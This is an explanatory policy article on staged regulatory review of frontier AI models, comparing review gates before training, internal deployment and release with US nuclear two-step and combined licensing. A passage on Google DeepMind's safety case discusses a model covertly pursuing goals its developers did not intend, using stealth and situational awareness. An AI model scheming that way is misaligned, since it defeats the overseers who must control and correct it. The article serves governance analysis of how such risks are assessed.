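# Staged regulatory review of frontier AI: before training, before internal deployment and before public release

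## What is a review gate, and where could one stand?

Under staged regulatory review, a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) must present evidence of safety at set points while it builds and releases a model, instead of answering for the model only after it reaches the market. The proposals concern frontier models, general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. A review gate is a point in development that the developer may not pass until a reviewer has examined its safety evidence. The reviewer might be a government agency, an outside auditor or a committee within the company, and may or may not hold a veto.

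The main places a gate could stand are before a large training run, before the company uses the model internally, and before the public gets it. US nuclear regulation offers a precedent, since for decades a utility needed a permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it. A reviewer's options at each gate depend on what exists by then, from only a plan to a working system that staff already rely on.

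### How a frontier model comes into being

The developer first decides how large the model will be and how much data and computation to spend on it, then buys or rents a cluster of specialised chips. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, counts the cluster as a stage that a regulator could license separately, and notes that many developers rent theirs from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Google or Amazon. The developer also collects and filters the training data. It can make some safety choices at this point, such as removing material that contains dangerous knowledge before training begins.

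A new model is a structure of random numbers, called weights, and can do nothing useful. During pretraining, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through it, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment for governments by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer also saves checkpoints, intermediate versions that staff can test while training continues.

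Pretraining produces a base model with broad knowledge. Developers then refine it with further training on selected examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs they want and penalises the ones they don't. Pretraining and this later work make up the training run.

Developers alternate between refining a model and testing it until they are satisfied with the results. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy on severe AI risks, provides for checks on various versions of a model before and after deployment. Some tests measure dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks. In others, a "red team" of testers looks for ways to make the model misbehave.

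The company can start using the model as soon as it is good enough to be useful. Employees may use it to write code or do AI research, and this counts as internal deployment even if the company never releases the model. Public knowledge of how companies build and use advanced models is limited, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds it especially limited for systems used only inside the company.

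Next, the developer often releases the model to a small group of testers or customers, and can still fix or withdraw it if something goes wrong. Public release follows, through a product, a paid interface or downloadable weights. Nobody can recall downloadable weights once people have copied them, and their safeguards are easier to remove. After release, developers keep fine-tuning the model and connecting it to new tools and data. Google repeats its full capability assessment only when a new version has gained enough ability to undermine the earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

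The first gate falls between planning and pretraining, and is easy to place because a training run has a definite start. The second, before internal deployment, is harder to place because testing a model requires running it, so a rule has to say which internal uses count as deployment. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it would extend its safety reviews to "large-scale internal deployments" of models with advanced AI research abilities, while the 2026 framework refers to "high-risk internal deployments". These phrases can cover different deployments. A single AI agent with permission to change the company's training code would be a small deployment but could be a dangerous one. The boundary of the third gate, before public release, is also unclear. Google may skip the full assessment for low-risk releases to a few trusted testers, provided its internal reviewers accept the remaining risk.

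A regulator need not use all three gates. Smith describes two options: a single licence before development starts, with conditions covering training and release, or a separate licence for each stage. Another design has one licence at deployment, which the regulator grants only if the developer trained the model safely. Smith's concern about regulating only at deployment is that a developer could train a frontier model on a poorly secured cluster and a competing country could steal it. Refusing a licence afterwards would punish the developer, but the other country would still have the weights.

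### What a developer would bring to the reviewer

The evidence is usually presented in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use and setting. Britain formally introduced the method for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and industries from carmaking to healthcare have since adopted it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how it might apply to frontier models.

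They divide a safety case into four parts. The scope is the system and the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who can use the model and with what safeguards. The objectives define "safe enough". The arguments are the reasons why the evidence shows that the developer has met the objectives. The evidence consists of test results, expert judgements and other observable facts. In their sketch, the scope is a model that anyone with a free account can use online. The objective is to keep the yearly chance that the model causes an event killing 1,000 or more people below one in ten million. The argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause such harm even if it tried. The evidence includes evaluation results, a report from outside red-teamers and a forecast of how far later enhancements could raise the model's abilities.

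Google DeepMind has published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company claims that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It argues that an AI would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and an adequate understanding of its own situation to do so. Based on tests on stand-in tasks, it concluded that the model lacked at least one of these.

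Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) reviewed the safety case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* and found problems in every part. The scope was "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The objective was to avoid "severe harm", which the document did not define. Barrett and colleagues challenged the argument by citing accidents in which ordinary changes did enormous damage without any stealth. In 2012 an erroneous code deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital caused 45 minutes of runaway orders and lost more than $460 million, and in 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Google DeepMind supported its premise that humans under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm by citing threat modelling and examples that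 the reviewers could not find in the paper. Even if the stealth tests were perfectly accurate, the conclusion would not follow. It was also unclear whether the safety case had played any part in the decision to deploy the model.

Both of these safety cases argue that the model is unable to cause harm. Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to take this form and warned that the argument would stop working once models acquired dangerous capabilities. That may already have happened for biological weapons. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. A developer in that position has to argue that its safeguards will hold or that the model will not use its abilities to do harm. In 2024 Buhl and colleagues found no well-established methods for supporting either argument.

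Companies now use safety cases mostly for late decisions. Google requires one when a model reaches a "critical capability level", at which it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. An internal governance body must then accept the remaining risk. Google requires this review only before external release for misuse by outsiders, but also before high-risk internal use for risks from automated AI research. It does not require the review before further development, although it asks for adequate security around the weights at that stage.

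Feakins and colleagues think that frontier AI developers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the method. Engineers regard an aircraft engine as safe because of careful decisions from the design stage onwards, with testing as one step among many, whereas a typical AI safety case is an argument, made at deployment, that the tests found nothing bad. Feakins and colleagues also object to dividing the argument into separate cases, such as a "pretraining safety case". If they are right, staged review would work best with a single case that is extended at each gate. A longer case does not guarantee a better one, though, and Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that time pressure and AI-generated paperwork can produce a coherent-looking case without anyone in charge having understood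 the system.

### Notice, disclosure, review and approval

The same three points can carry a range of duties, which differ mainly in who has to prove what. The weakest duty is notice, which only requires the developer to tell the regulator, accurately, that it is training or planning a model of a certain kind. If the regulator thinks the model is dangerous, it must show this and find some other legal power to act.

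Disclosure goes further, because the developer submits or publishes its safety evidence. Buhl and colleagues describe a version where developers submit safety cases to a regulator that has no power to penalise them or restrict deployment. The regulator learns how the best-informed companies manage risk and can write better rules later. The developer must give a truthful account, but anyone who objects must still show that the model is dangerous, and the model can be in use before anyone has read the evidence.

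If a reviewer has no veto, the developer must still wait while the reviewer examines the evidence and reports on it. They share the burden, since the developer must make an argument that withstands criticism and the reviewer must find its flaws, but the developer can proceed even if doubts remain. Any pressure on a developer that does so comes from outside the review, perhaps from publicity, its own board, or a court that later considers whether it was negligent.

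Approval puts the whole burden of proof on the developer. Safety-case practice assumes that a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise, and Buhl and colleagues note that some regimes in nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail require a regulator to accept the safety case before it licenses a facility. If the evidence is inconclusive, a model that needs approval stays at its current stage, whereas under the three weaker duties it moves ahead. Tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in the world, so inconclusive evidence is likely to be common. The choice between review and approval may then decide more cases than the quality of the evidence does.

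Notice and disclosure are not strictly gates, because nobody has to examine anything before the developer proceeds. They belong on the same scale because a legislature can start with one and strengthen it. Buhl and colleagues suggest starting with a disclosure duty and adding enforcement powers later if there is evidence that future models pose serious risks.

Approval also takes the most resources to run. The outside review of the Gemini case took six people about a day a week for three months, and it covered one type of risk in one model. Smith adds that expertise in machine learning sits mostly in industry and universities, so a licensing agency would have to recruit it. Companies do run their own approval gates. According to Google (2026), for example, a Launch Review forum approves model releases at Google DeepMind. At such gates the developer judges its own case, and the *International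 AI Safety Report 2026* found no established mechanism for validating these decisions before release.

### Why rules count computation

A regulator also has to decide which models must stop at a gate. Before training there are no capabilities to measure, so lawmakers have used compute thresholds, which are amounts of training computation above which a rule applies. Computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, which would take about 53,000 A100s a week at that speed. A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but a later order revoked it in January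 2025.

Heim and Koessler give several reasons for the choice. Developers can estimate the figure before training starts. More computation has tended to bring more capability, and with it more risk. The figure also tracks cost, so small developers mostly escape the rule. The rule is hard to evade, since cutting computation generally means building a weaker model. Outsiders such as cloud companies can in principle check the figure, but existing threshold rules rely on what developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of verifying it, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

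Sources also disagree about which computation to count. A recital of the AI Act includes computation spent on fine-tuning and on generating synthetic data. Heim and Koessler would count pretraining alone, partly because fine-tuning then usually added only around 1%. That reason looks weaker now that capability gains come increasingly from later training. Even they treat a threshold only as a first filter for choosing which models to scrutinize, with safeguards chosen after closer study. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, likewise calls a threshold a useful pre-screen but not sufficient, because models can also gain ability from computation spent while they are in use.

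### Early or late

Before training, a compute estimate is among the few hard numbers a reviewer can have. The reviewer must otherwise rely on plans, experience with earlier models and a capability forecast, which predicts what the finished model will be able to do. But no weights exist yet for anyone to steal or misuse, so a refusal at this gate prevents every harm the model could have done. Before public release, the reviewer can test the model itself with its safeguards in place, but by then a thief may already have the weights, and the company may have relied on the model in its own research. A review before internal deployment falls between the two, both in what the reviewer can know and in how much harm a refusal can prevent. At which of these points does a reviewer know enough to justify a decision, while there is still enough harm left to prevent?

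## How does the US nuclear licence split one decision in two?

US nuclear regulators faced the same timing problem in the 1950s. Much of the safety information they wanted about a reactor would not exist until engineers had finished the design, and by then the company would have spent a great deal of money. So they decided twice, first on a construction permit and later on an operating licence, which lets the company load fuel and start the reactor.

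The rules for both steps are in Title 10, Part 50 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR Part 50). The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ran the process until 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over. Every commercial reactor operating in the United States in July 2020 had been licensed in these two steps, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*. Since 1989, companies have been able to apply instead for a combined licence, which covers both building and running a reactor.

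### Permission to build

The main document in an application for a construction permit is a preliminary safety analysis report. In it, the company describes the reactor and the site, analyses hypothetical accidents, and explains which features would prevent them or limit the damage. The company must also submit an environmental review and an assessment of whether the power is needed, according to the NRC's public brochure *Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*.

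NRC staff check the proposal against the regulations and publish their findings. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent group of technical experts, gives the commission its own opinion. A licensing board of one lawyer and two technical experts then holds a public hearing. The Atomic Energy Act requires this hearing even if nobody contests the application (Federal Register notice, 2026). Members of the public can submit statements or ask to join the case as full parties.

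The company may not have finished its design by this point. Under section 50.35 of the regulations, which FindLaw reproduces, the NRC can still issue a permit if it makes four findings:

1. The applicant has described the proposed design, including the main engineering criteria, and has identified the major features that protect the public.
2. The applicant will supply the missing technical information in its final safety analysis report, and that information can reasonably wait until then.
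3. If any safety feature still needs research and development, the applicant has described the feature and will carry out a research programme "reasonably designed" to resolve the safety questions about it.
4. There is reasonable assurance that the research will resolve those questions by the latest completion date in the application, and that the company can build and run the plant at that site without undue risk to the public.

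Suppose a company wants to use a new emergency cooling system that nobody has tested at full scale. The NRC needs to know what the system is supposed to do, which experiments would show whether it does, and whether the company can finish them before it finishes the plant. It doesn't yet need proof that the system works. The reviewers therefore judge the research plan as well as the reactor, and they decide which questions can wait. Section 50.35 gives them no formula for that decision and doesn't attach a probability to "reasonable assurance".

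The permit allows construction to go ahead, but it does not approve the safety of any particular design feature unless the company asks for that approval and the NRC writes it into the permit. A company that has finished designing its containment building, for instance, could ask the NRC to approve that design in the original permit or in a later amendment. The safety of all other features remains undecided, and the NRC can require regular reports on how the research is going.

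### Permission to run

During construction the company completes the design and works out how it will operate the plant. It then submits a final safety analysis report, which covers the finished design, the plant's operating limits, its expected response to accidents and the emergency plans. The NRC reviews the emergency plans with the Federal Emergency Management Agency. The committee on reactor safeguards reviews the application again. This time the NRC holds a public hearing only if it grants a request from someone with an interest in the outcome.

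Section 50.57, *Issuance of operating license* (eCFR, July 2026 version), lists the findings the NRC must make before it issues an operating licence. The NRC must find that the company has substantially completed the plant and has built it in line with the permit, the application and the law. It must also find reasonable assurance that the company can run the plant without endangering public health and safety, and that it will follow the regulations. The company must be technically qualified and, unless it is an electric utility, financially qualified. The licence must not harm national defence and security or public health.

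Construction need only be "substantially completed", so the NRC can license a plant with unfinished items, provided it sets conditions that keep the public safe while the company finishes them. The NRC has less discretion over the design, because Section 50.35 bars it from issuing an operating licence until it has the complete final safety analysis report and has found reasonable assurance that the final design will not endanger the public.

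### Testing at low power

After building a reactor, a company can switch it on and learn how it behaves before running it at full power. If a hearing is holding up the operating licence, the company can ask for permission to test the reactor at no more than 1% of full power, and for further operation short of full power. Opponents can object only on matters relevant to the limited operation requested. If anyone opposes the request, the presiding officer must make findings on the disputed points before ruling on it.

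Low-power tests let engineers check their calculations against the real chain reaction, control rods and instruments. An accident could also release much less radioactive material, because less builds up at low power. But once the chain reaction starts, the fuel becomes highly radioactive and parts of the building may need decontamination, even if the plant never sells any electricity.

| Step | What the NRC knows | What it decides | What it leaves open |
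|---|---|---|---|
| Construction permit | The site, the main design criteria, a preliminary accident analysis and a list of unsolved safety questions | The company may build, because a safe plant at this site looks achievable | The results of the research, the safety of most individual features, and whether the plant will ever run |
| Low-power licence | The final design and the nearly finished plant | The company may load fuel and test the reactor at a small fraction of its power | Disputes that matter only at higher power |
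| Full operating licence | The final design, the finished plant and any results from low-power tests | The company may run the plant within set limits | Unfinished items under conditions, and how the plant will behave over decades of use |

The NRC is rewriting much of this procedure. It proposed a package of changes in July 2026, and its chairman hoped to put a final version before the commission around the end of the year or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. Most of the rules on what a safety report must contain date from 1968. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) explains that the proposal would tie the detail in a permit application more closely to the findings in section 50.35, so a company could leave out detail the NRC doesn't need to make them.

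Other changes affect who examines the evidence and when. A rule that the NRC finalised in October will start contested hearings before its staff finish their technical review, and aims to complete most hearings in about a year. It does not change the standards for a licence, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). A November rule directs the safeguards committee to focus on new kinds of reactor and other significant safety issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Part 53, a new set of licensing rules for reactors of any technology, repeats the existing findings for an incomplete design almost word for word in the text that CustomsMobile carries.

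### The unions against Fermi 1

Leaving safety questions open during construction was controversial from the start. The first contested licensing case the AEC decided under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 concerned this practice and ended with the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961).

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company applied to build the reactor later known as Fermi 1 at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit and 30 from the centre of Toledo. It was a relatively new type of reactor called a "breeder". Its fast neutrons would turn a surrounding blanket of uranium-238 into plutonium, producing about 1.2 times as much nuclear fuel as the reactor used. Eight safety rods would hang above it from an electromagnet, ready to drop in and stop the reaction. The steel-clad building around it would be able to contain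 an explosion equal to 1,000 pounds of TNT, which was larger than any expert witness thought an accident was likely to cause.

The AEC's own safeguards committee was, in the court's words, "at best noncommittal" about whether the reactor would be safe to run. The AEC granted a provisional construction permit anyway, in August 1956, without a public hearing. It did so on the condition that the company show the final design was safe before operating the plant.

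Three unions, of electrical, car and paper workers, asked the AEC to let them oppose the permit. After hearings from January to August 1957, the commission upheld the permit in 1958 and again in 1959. It found reasonable assurance that a reactor "of the general type proposed" could run at the site without undue risk. It also admitted that nobody had "positively established" that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of releasing significant amounts of radioactive material. The commission expected research to settle that question before the plant started up, and said it would then apply a stricter test.

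The unions argued that the law required the AEC to make the same definitive safety finding before construction as before operation. A federal appeals court agreed in June 1960 and set the permit aside. It added that the AEC needed "compelling reasons" to allow a reactor so close to a large city.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision on 12 June 1961. Justice William Brennan's majority opinion began with the Atomic Energy Act, under which a company gets a permit, builds the plant and then applies for a licence. The Act clearly required a positive safety finding before operation but did not specify what the AEC had to find before construction, so the court turned to the AEC's regulations. The version of section 50.35 then in force required only reasonable assurance about the "general type" of reactor and let the company supply missing information later. Today's stricter version also requires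 a research programme and a deadline for resolving open questions. The court found nothing in the law about "compelling reasons".

Brennan also thought the arrangement made practical sense because reactor technology was changing quickly and engineers might solve a problem while building the plant. The AEC had issued all nine of its provisional permits for developmental power reactors this way, and the congressional committee that supervised the agency had never asked it to stop.

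The majority and the dissenters disagreed about what Congress had wanted. In 1954 industry witnesses had complained that a company might spend large sums on a reactor and then be unable to get a licence. Congress left the wording as it was, which the majority took as a sign that it meant the second decision to be a real one. Senator Hubert Humphrey worried instead that officials would feel obliged to license a plant once a company had paid for it. He proposed an amendment to require the licensing procedures before any construction permit, but withdrew it after the senator in charge of the bill assured him that a permit and a licence were equivalent. The majority thought this exchange was about hearings and public notice, while the dissenters thought it was about safety.

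### Would the money decide?

The unions' underlying fear was that the AEC could not refuse a licence after the company had made an enormous investment. The majority answered that the AEC had no authority to consider the investment, as the government and the company both conceded. The company had accepted the risk that "all its funds may go for naught". Before it could run the reactor, the company would need a full hazards report, a public report from the safeguards committee and a definitive safety finding. The unions could demand a hearing and appeal to the courts. Even then, the company would have to raise the reactor's power in steps, with a public hearing at each one.

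Justice William Douglas, joined by Justice Hugo Black, didn't believe this would be enough. He read the Act as requiring the safety finding before construction or not at all. He also expected officials to feel pressure once a company had invested millions, when "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". That pressure would come partly from the wish to save the investment and partly from the regulator's own position, because "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'"

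The majority had a good answer to the first kind of pressure but a weaker one to the second. A law can forbid officials to count the company's money as a reason for approval, but it can't easily stop them from wanting their earlier decision to look sensible. Since "reasonable assurance" is a matter of judgement, an official could favour approval without mentioning the cost, and perhaps without noticing. The courts could check whether the AEC had followed the procedure and had evidence for its finding, but such a bias would be hard to prove.

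Workers filled the Fermi reactor's main cooling system with liquid sodium in December 1960, according to the NRC's *Fermi* history. The Supreme Court ruled only six months later on whether the company should have had a permit to build the reactor.

### The meltdown of 1966

Fermi 1 started its first chain reaction in August 1963. The operators kept it at very low power until December 1965, when the AEC granted a high-power licence and they began testing it at higher levels.

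*Nuclear Plant Accidents* (Lochbaum, 2016), an account for the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes warnings during these tests. In June 1966, instruments showed that the sodium leaving one fuel assembly was 20 to 25% hotter than the sodium leaving others, and by August the difference was 40 to 47%. Workers thought the sensors might be faulty, so they moved four assemblies to see whether the high readings moved with them, and restarted the reactor on 4 October. The next afternoon, some temperatures were still too high, and the control rods were further out of the core than they should have been at that power. At 3:09 pm, radiation alarms went off and the operators shut the reactor down.

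Two fuel assemblies had partly melted. The reactor was producing 31 megawatts of heat at the time, according to *Outline of Fuel Melting Incident and Subsequent Work* (Tashimo, 1970). An archived history, *Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant Unit 1*, gives the first core's maximum as 200 megawatts, so the reactor was at about 15% of that maximum. Some later accounts put the power at 30% or 50%.

The cause was a safety feature that designers had added because they worried molten fuel might collect at the bottom of the vessel and restart the chain reaction. It consisted of metal guides to spread the fuel out, with zirconium liners to withstand the heat. Two pieces of liner came loose, and the flowing sodium carried them up against the core. They blocked about 97% of the coolant to the two assemblies, according to *Meltdown Proof* (Lochbaum, 2013). No abnormal release of radioactivity reached the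 environment. The reactor restarted three years and nine months later, without the liners.

Douglas predicted that the AEC would approve a doubtful plant because of the money already invested in it. The accident supports him less than it seems to, because a loose piece of metal doesn't show that the AEC did this. The part wasn't in the original plans. Touran (2022), a nuclear engineer, dates its installation to 1959, three years after the AEC first granted the permit. A final safety ruling in 1956 would therefore have covered a reactor without the part that later broke. This supports the majority's view that designs change during construction, although Brennan expected the changes to solve problems and this one created a problem.

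The second review also missed the problem, although the liners were in place by the time the AEC licensed the reactor to run and anyone could have asked what would happen if one came off. Lochbaum thinks asking this when the designers proposed the change could have prevented the accident. A stricter first review might have helped if it had required the company to get approval for each later design change. The staged increase in power produced warnings months before the fuel melted, but test stages only protect people if bad results halt the tests, and the operators carried on.

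### Four plants that met trouble late

Cases in which regulators had serious doubts about a nearly finished plant are a better test of Douglas's prediction. Four such cases from the 1980s had different outcomes.

In January 1984 an NRC licensing board refused to license the Byron plant in Illinois. The board had lost confidence in the quality checks on contractors' work, so it couldn't be sure the company had built the plant properly. An appeal board sent the case back for more evidence. The licensing board then heard about reinspections of the work and approved the plant that October. The board had objected because evidence was missing, and the company later produced some, so the approval wasn't necessarily a result of the momentum that Douglas described. Byron shows that a board could refuse to license a costly plant, but that the refusal might not last long.

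The NRC issued a low-power licence for the Diablo Canyon plant in California in September 1981. Within days the company found that its engineers had used the wrong diagram when they worked out the earthquake supports for one of the two reactors, a mistake the NRC's own review had missed. The NRC suspended the licence in November, before the company had loaded any fuel. Independent checks found more errors, and the company made extensive repairs. Low-power testing did not begin until 1984, and the NRC approved full power for the first reactor in November 1984.

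The Zimmer plant in Ohio never ran as a nuclear plant. The NRC halted safety-related construction in November 1982 because of poor quality control, when the owners considered the plant about 97% complete. The owners had spent well over a billion dollars, but they decided in January 1984 to convert it to burn coal because of the cost of checking and redoing the work. The NRC therefore never had to make a final decision on whether to license it as a nuclear plant. It had used its power to stop work during construction, after the construction permit and before the operating licence.

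Shoreham, on Long Island, comes closest to what Douglas feared. In 1983 Suffolk County concluded that nobody could safely evacuate the area and refused to take part in emergency planning. The NRC still granted a low-power licence in 1985, because its rules didn't require an approved plan for the surrounding area before testing at up to 5% of full power. In 1987 it changed its rules so that it could license a plant on the owner's emergency plan if local governments refused to cooperate, and in April 1989 it granted Shoreham a full-power licence. The NRC could reasonably argue that a county shouldn't have a veto over a federal licence, but it had loosened a requirement while a finished plant was waiting for a licence. Shoreham never opened commercially, because its owner had already agreed with New York State to close it. The plant had cost more than $5 billion, and the low-power tests had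 left it with radioactive fuel and contaminated equipment.

The NRC did not finally refuse an operating licence in any of these cases, though it was willing to impose long and expensive delays. That fits Douglas's prediction, but it also fits the simpler explanation that owners can usually fix a nearly finished plant if they are willing to pay. The wider numbers don't show which explanation is right. The NRC's brochure lists 126 operating licences over about five decades, and roughly 100 other plants that began the licensing process but did not complete it "for various reasons". Some of those owners may have given up because they expected a refusal, while others may have run out of money or customers. Cases in which a reviewer had doubts about a finished plant but approved it anyway would matter most to Douglas's argument, and they are the hardest to count.

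## Why did nuclear regulators add a combined licence, and which model fits AI?

Under two-step licensing, a finished plant could sit idle while people argued over its design. In April 1989 the NRC published new rules, 10 CFR Part 52, which let a company settle most safety questions before construction. Part 52 did not replace two-step licensing (Federal Register, 2007), so companies can still choose either process.

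When the NRC issued the rule, Part 52, it explained in the Federal Register that it wanted the industry to build standard designs, which it expected to be safer. It also wanted to resolve safety and environmental questions before a plant existed. Some commenters blamed the licensing process for the decline of nuclear power. The Union of Concerned Scientists replied that a licensing proceeding without uncertainty was a sham. The NRC answered that Part 52 kept the uncertainty but moved it to the beginning of the process.

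Opponents also argued that the law required two steps, citing the Supreme Court's decision on Fermi 1. The NRC read the decision as allowing regulators to leave the final safety finding until after construction, but not requiring them to. The NRC also pointed to a 1954 congressional hearing, where industry witnesses asked for a single licence with conditions and the committee's chairman told them the bill already allowed one.

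### Approving sites and designs in advance

Part 52 lets companies settle some questions before anyone applies to build a particular plant. An early site permit approves a location for 10 to 20 years. The applicant estimates what a future plant would discharge and how the plant would affect the area. An applicant that wants to start preparing the ground must also have a plan for restoring the site in case nobody builds there.

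A design certification does the same for a reactor. The NRC approves the design through a public rulemaking, and any company can then cite it in an application without arguing the same points again. The designer and the NRC can change the certified design only if the change is necessary to protect the public or to meet the regulations in force when it was certified. A company needs an exemption to depart from the certified part of the design at its own plant.

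The NRC asked for more evidence for newer designs. It expected some mix of experience, tests and analysis for water-cooled reactors with new passive safety features, which rely less on pumps and other active equipment. Reactors with other coolants would probably need a full-scale prototype. The NRC thought it "very unlikely" that it would certify any advanced design on analysis alone.

The eCFR's *Subpart C—Combined Licenses* allows applicants to use a certified design and an approved site but requires neither. The NRC holds its main hearing before construction, and the licence lists the checks that the finished plant must pass.

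### Writing the final exam first

These checks are the inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria, or ITAAC. Together they must be enough to show that the company has built the plant it promised and that the plant will operate within its licence. Most come from the certified design and the rest are specific to the site. One at the Vogtle plant in Georgia required the coating inside the containment building to have a dry density of at least 100 pounds per cubic foot.

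The company carries out the checks and sends the NRC a notice as it completes each one. NRC staff review the notices and inspect a sample of the work themselves. When the company reports that it has finished, the NRC decides whether the plant meets all the criteria. The company may not load fuel until the NRC finds that it does.

The Department of Energy wanted no public hearing at this stage, since a test result either meets a criterion or doesn't. The NRC doubted that every criterion would be so clear and kept a limited hearing. Opponents can argue that the plant fails the criteria, but they cannot reopen the design. If they think the licence itself is inadequate, they have to petition the NRC separately.

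The NRC defended this limit with a calculation. One citizens' group had said that opponents would have a 50% chance of winning in a perfectly fair proceeding. The NRC replied that if they could argue each design question twice, their chance of winning at least once would be 1 − (0.5 × 0.5), or 75%. This assumes the two reviews are independent, which they wouldn't be if both used the same evidence. Still, in any system with several stages of review, a second review mainly gives the losing side another try unless it considers new evidence or a different question.

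### Vogtle 3 and 4

Two new reactors at Vogtle were the first to go through the whole Part 52 process. Southern Nuclear, the company in charge, received an early site permit in August 2009 and used a certified design, the Westinghouse AP1000. The dates in the table come mainly from the NRC's review of the project, *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report* (Nist and Lopez-Santiago, 2024). The original target years come from ENR's *NRC Cites Vogtle Safety Violations as Georgia Power Projects Construction Delays*.

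| Milestone | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Combined licence | 10 February 2012 | 10 February 2012 |
| Original target for operation | 2016 | 2017 |
| Company reports all ITAAC complete | 29 July 2022 | 20 July 2023 |
| NRC finds the criteria met and allows fuel loading | 3 August 2022 | 28 July 2023 |

The final decision took five days for Unit 3 and eight for Unit 4. Shoreham had waited about four years between its low-power and full-power licences. Unit 3 then spent almost a year in start-up work and entered commercial operation on 31 July 2023, roughly seven years late.

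Most of the delay therefore came before the final decision. Outside monitors had long told Georgia's utility regulator that construction was behind schedule, according to ENR, and Unit 3 needed more rework than Unit 4. The NRC (2021) reported apparent violations in how workers had separated electrical cables. It saw no immediate safety concern, because the reactor contained no fuel and the company had to fix the cables before loading any.

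Licensing still took up a lot of time during construction. By August 2023 the NRC had completed 195 requests to amend the Vogtle licences, and 104 of them included an exemption from the top level of the certified design. One ITAAC specified nitrogen for a flow test, so the company needed an amendment and an exemption to use compressed air, although air was technically acceptable. It also had to request an amendment to edit a bibliography. When one batch of coating came out at 99.88 pounds per cubic foot instead of 100, somebody had to write an analysis to justify using it. The company also spent considerable effort merging and deleting checks, which cut Unit 3's ITAAC from 875 to 398.

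The average review of an amendment lengthened from 164 days in 2013 to 250 in 2016, and managers then set a target of 180. To avoid holding up work, the NRC could let the company make a change at its own risk during the review, provided the company would undo the change if the NRC refused the amendment.

Nist and Lopez-Santiago conclude that regulation caused no "unnecessary" delay, partly because the NRC usually approved amendments by the date the company requested. This is the NRC's assessment of itself, and the company may have chosen those dates to allow for a slow review. It also excludes the time the NRC spent on the original application. Even so, it is hard to blame licensing for most of a seven-year overrun when the company was still rebuilding parts of the plant. The owner of another pair of AP1000s, at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina, received its combined licences in March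 2012 and abandoned construction in July 2017. Early approval had removed a legal risk, but the owner still couldn't build the plant at an acceptable cost.

The certified design was also not fully settled. Southern Nuclear switched its application to revision 19 of the AP1000 design document in June 2011, according to an NRC safety report, less than eight months before it received the licence. The hundred or so exemptions came later. Standardisation did help with the second reactor, though. NRC inspectors spent 29% more hours than planned checking Unit 3's ITAAC, but 32% fewer than planned on Unit 4's.

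### Back to two steps

Companies developing new kinds of reactor have since returned to Part 50. In December 2023, Kairos Power received a construction permit for Hermes, a test reactor in Tennessee that will be cooled by molten salt. TerraPower applied in March 2024 to build its Natrium reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming, according to POWER Magazine's *A Historic First*. The NRC issued the permit on 9 March 2026. Like Fermi 1, Natrium is a sodium-cooled fast reactor.

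Lutz and White (2024) explain in *Nuclear Reactor Licensing 101* that a complete safety analysis is harder for such designs because engineers have little experience of running or testing them. The two-step route lets a company postpone part of that analysis, so it doesn't need to predict every detail that a combined licence would fix. Vogtle shows that a company that fixes a design too early under a combined licence may have to ask permission for hundreds of changes.

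TerraPower began building its Natrium plant in Kemmerer in April 2026 (Nuclear News, *TerraPower begins construction on Natrium power plant in Kemmerer*, 2026). Its lead contractor withdrew in September, but TerraPower still aims to have the plant in service in 2031 (Bleizeffer, *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates’ Natrium nuclear power plant project*, 2026). The NRC also issued construction permits in 2026 for a small water-cooled reactor at Clinch River, Tennessee, and for four gas-cooled reactors at a Dow site in Texas. The NRC (2026) counts the Texas permit as the year's third for an advanced reactor.

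Part 53, which the NRC published on 30 March 2026, allows both models. Under the eCFR's *Subpart H—Licenses, Certifications, and Approvals*, a company can apply for a construction permit and then an operating licence, or for a combined licence. It can use an approved site or design with either. It can also get a manufacturing licence to build reactors in a factory and install them at sites that have their own permits. A company can get limited permission to lay foundations earlier, provided it has a plan for undoing the work if the NRC rejects the plant.

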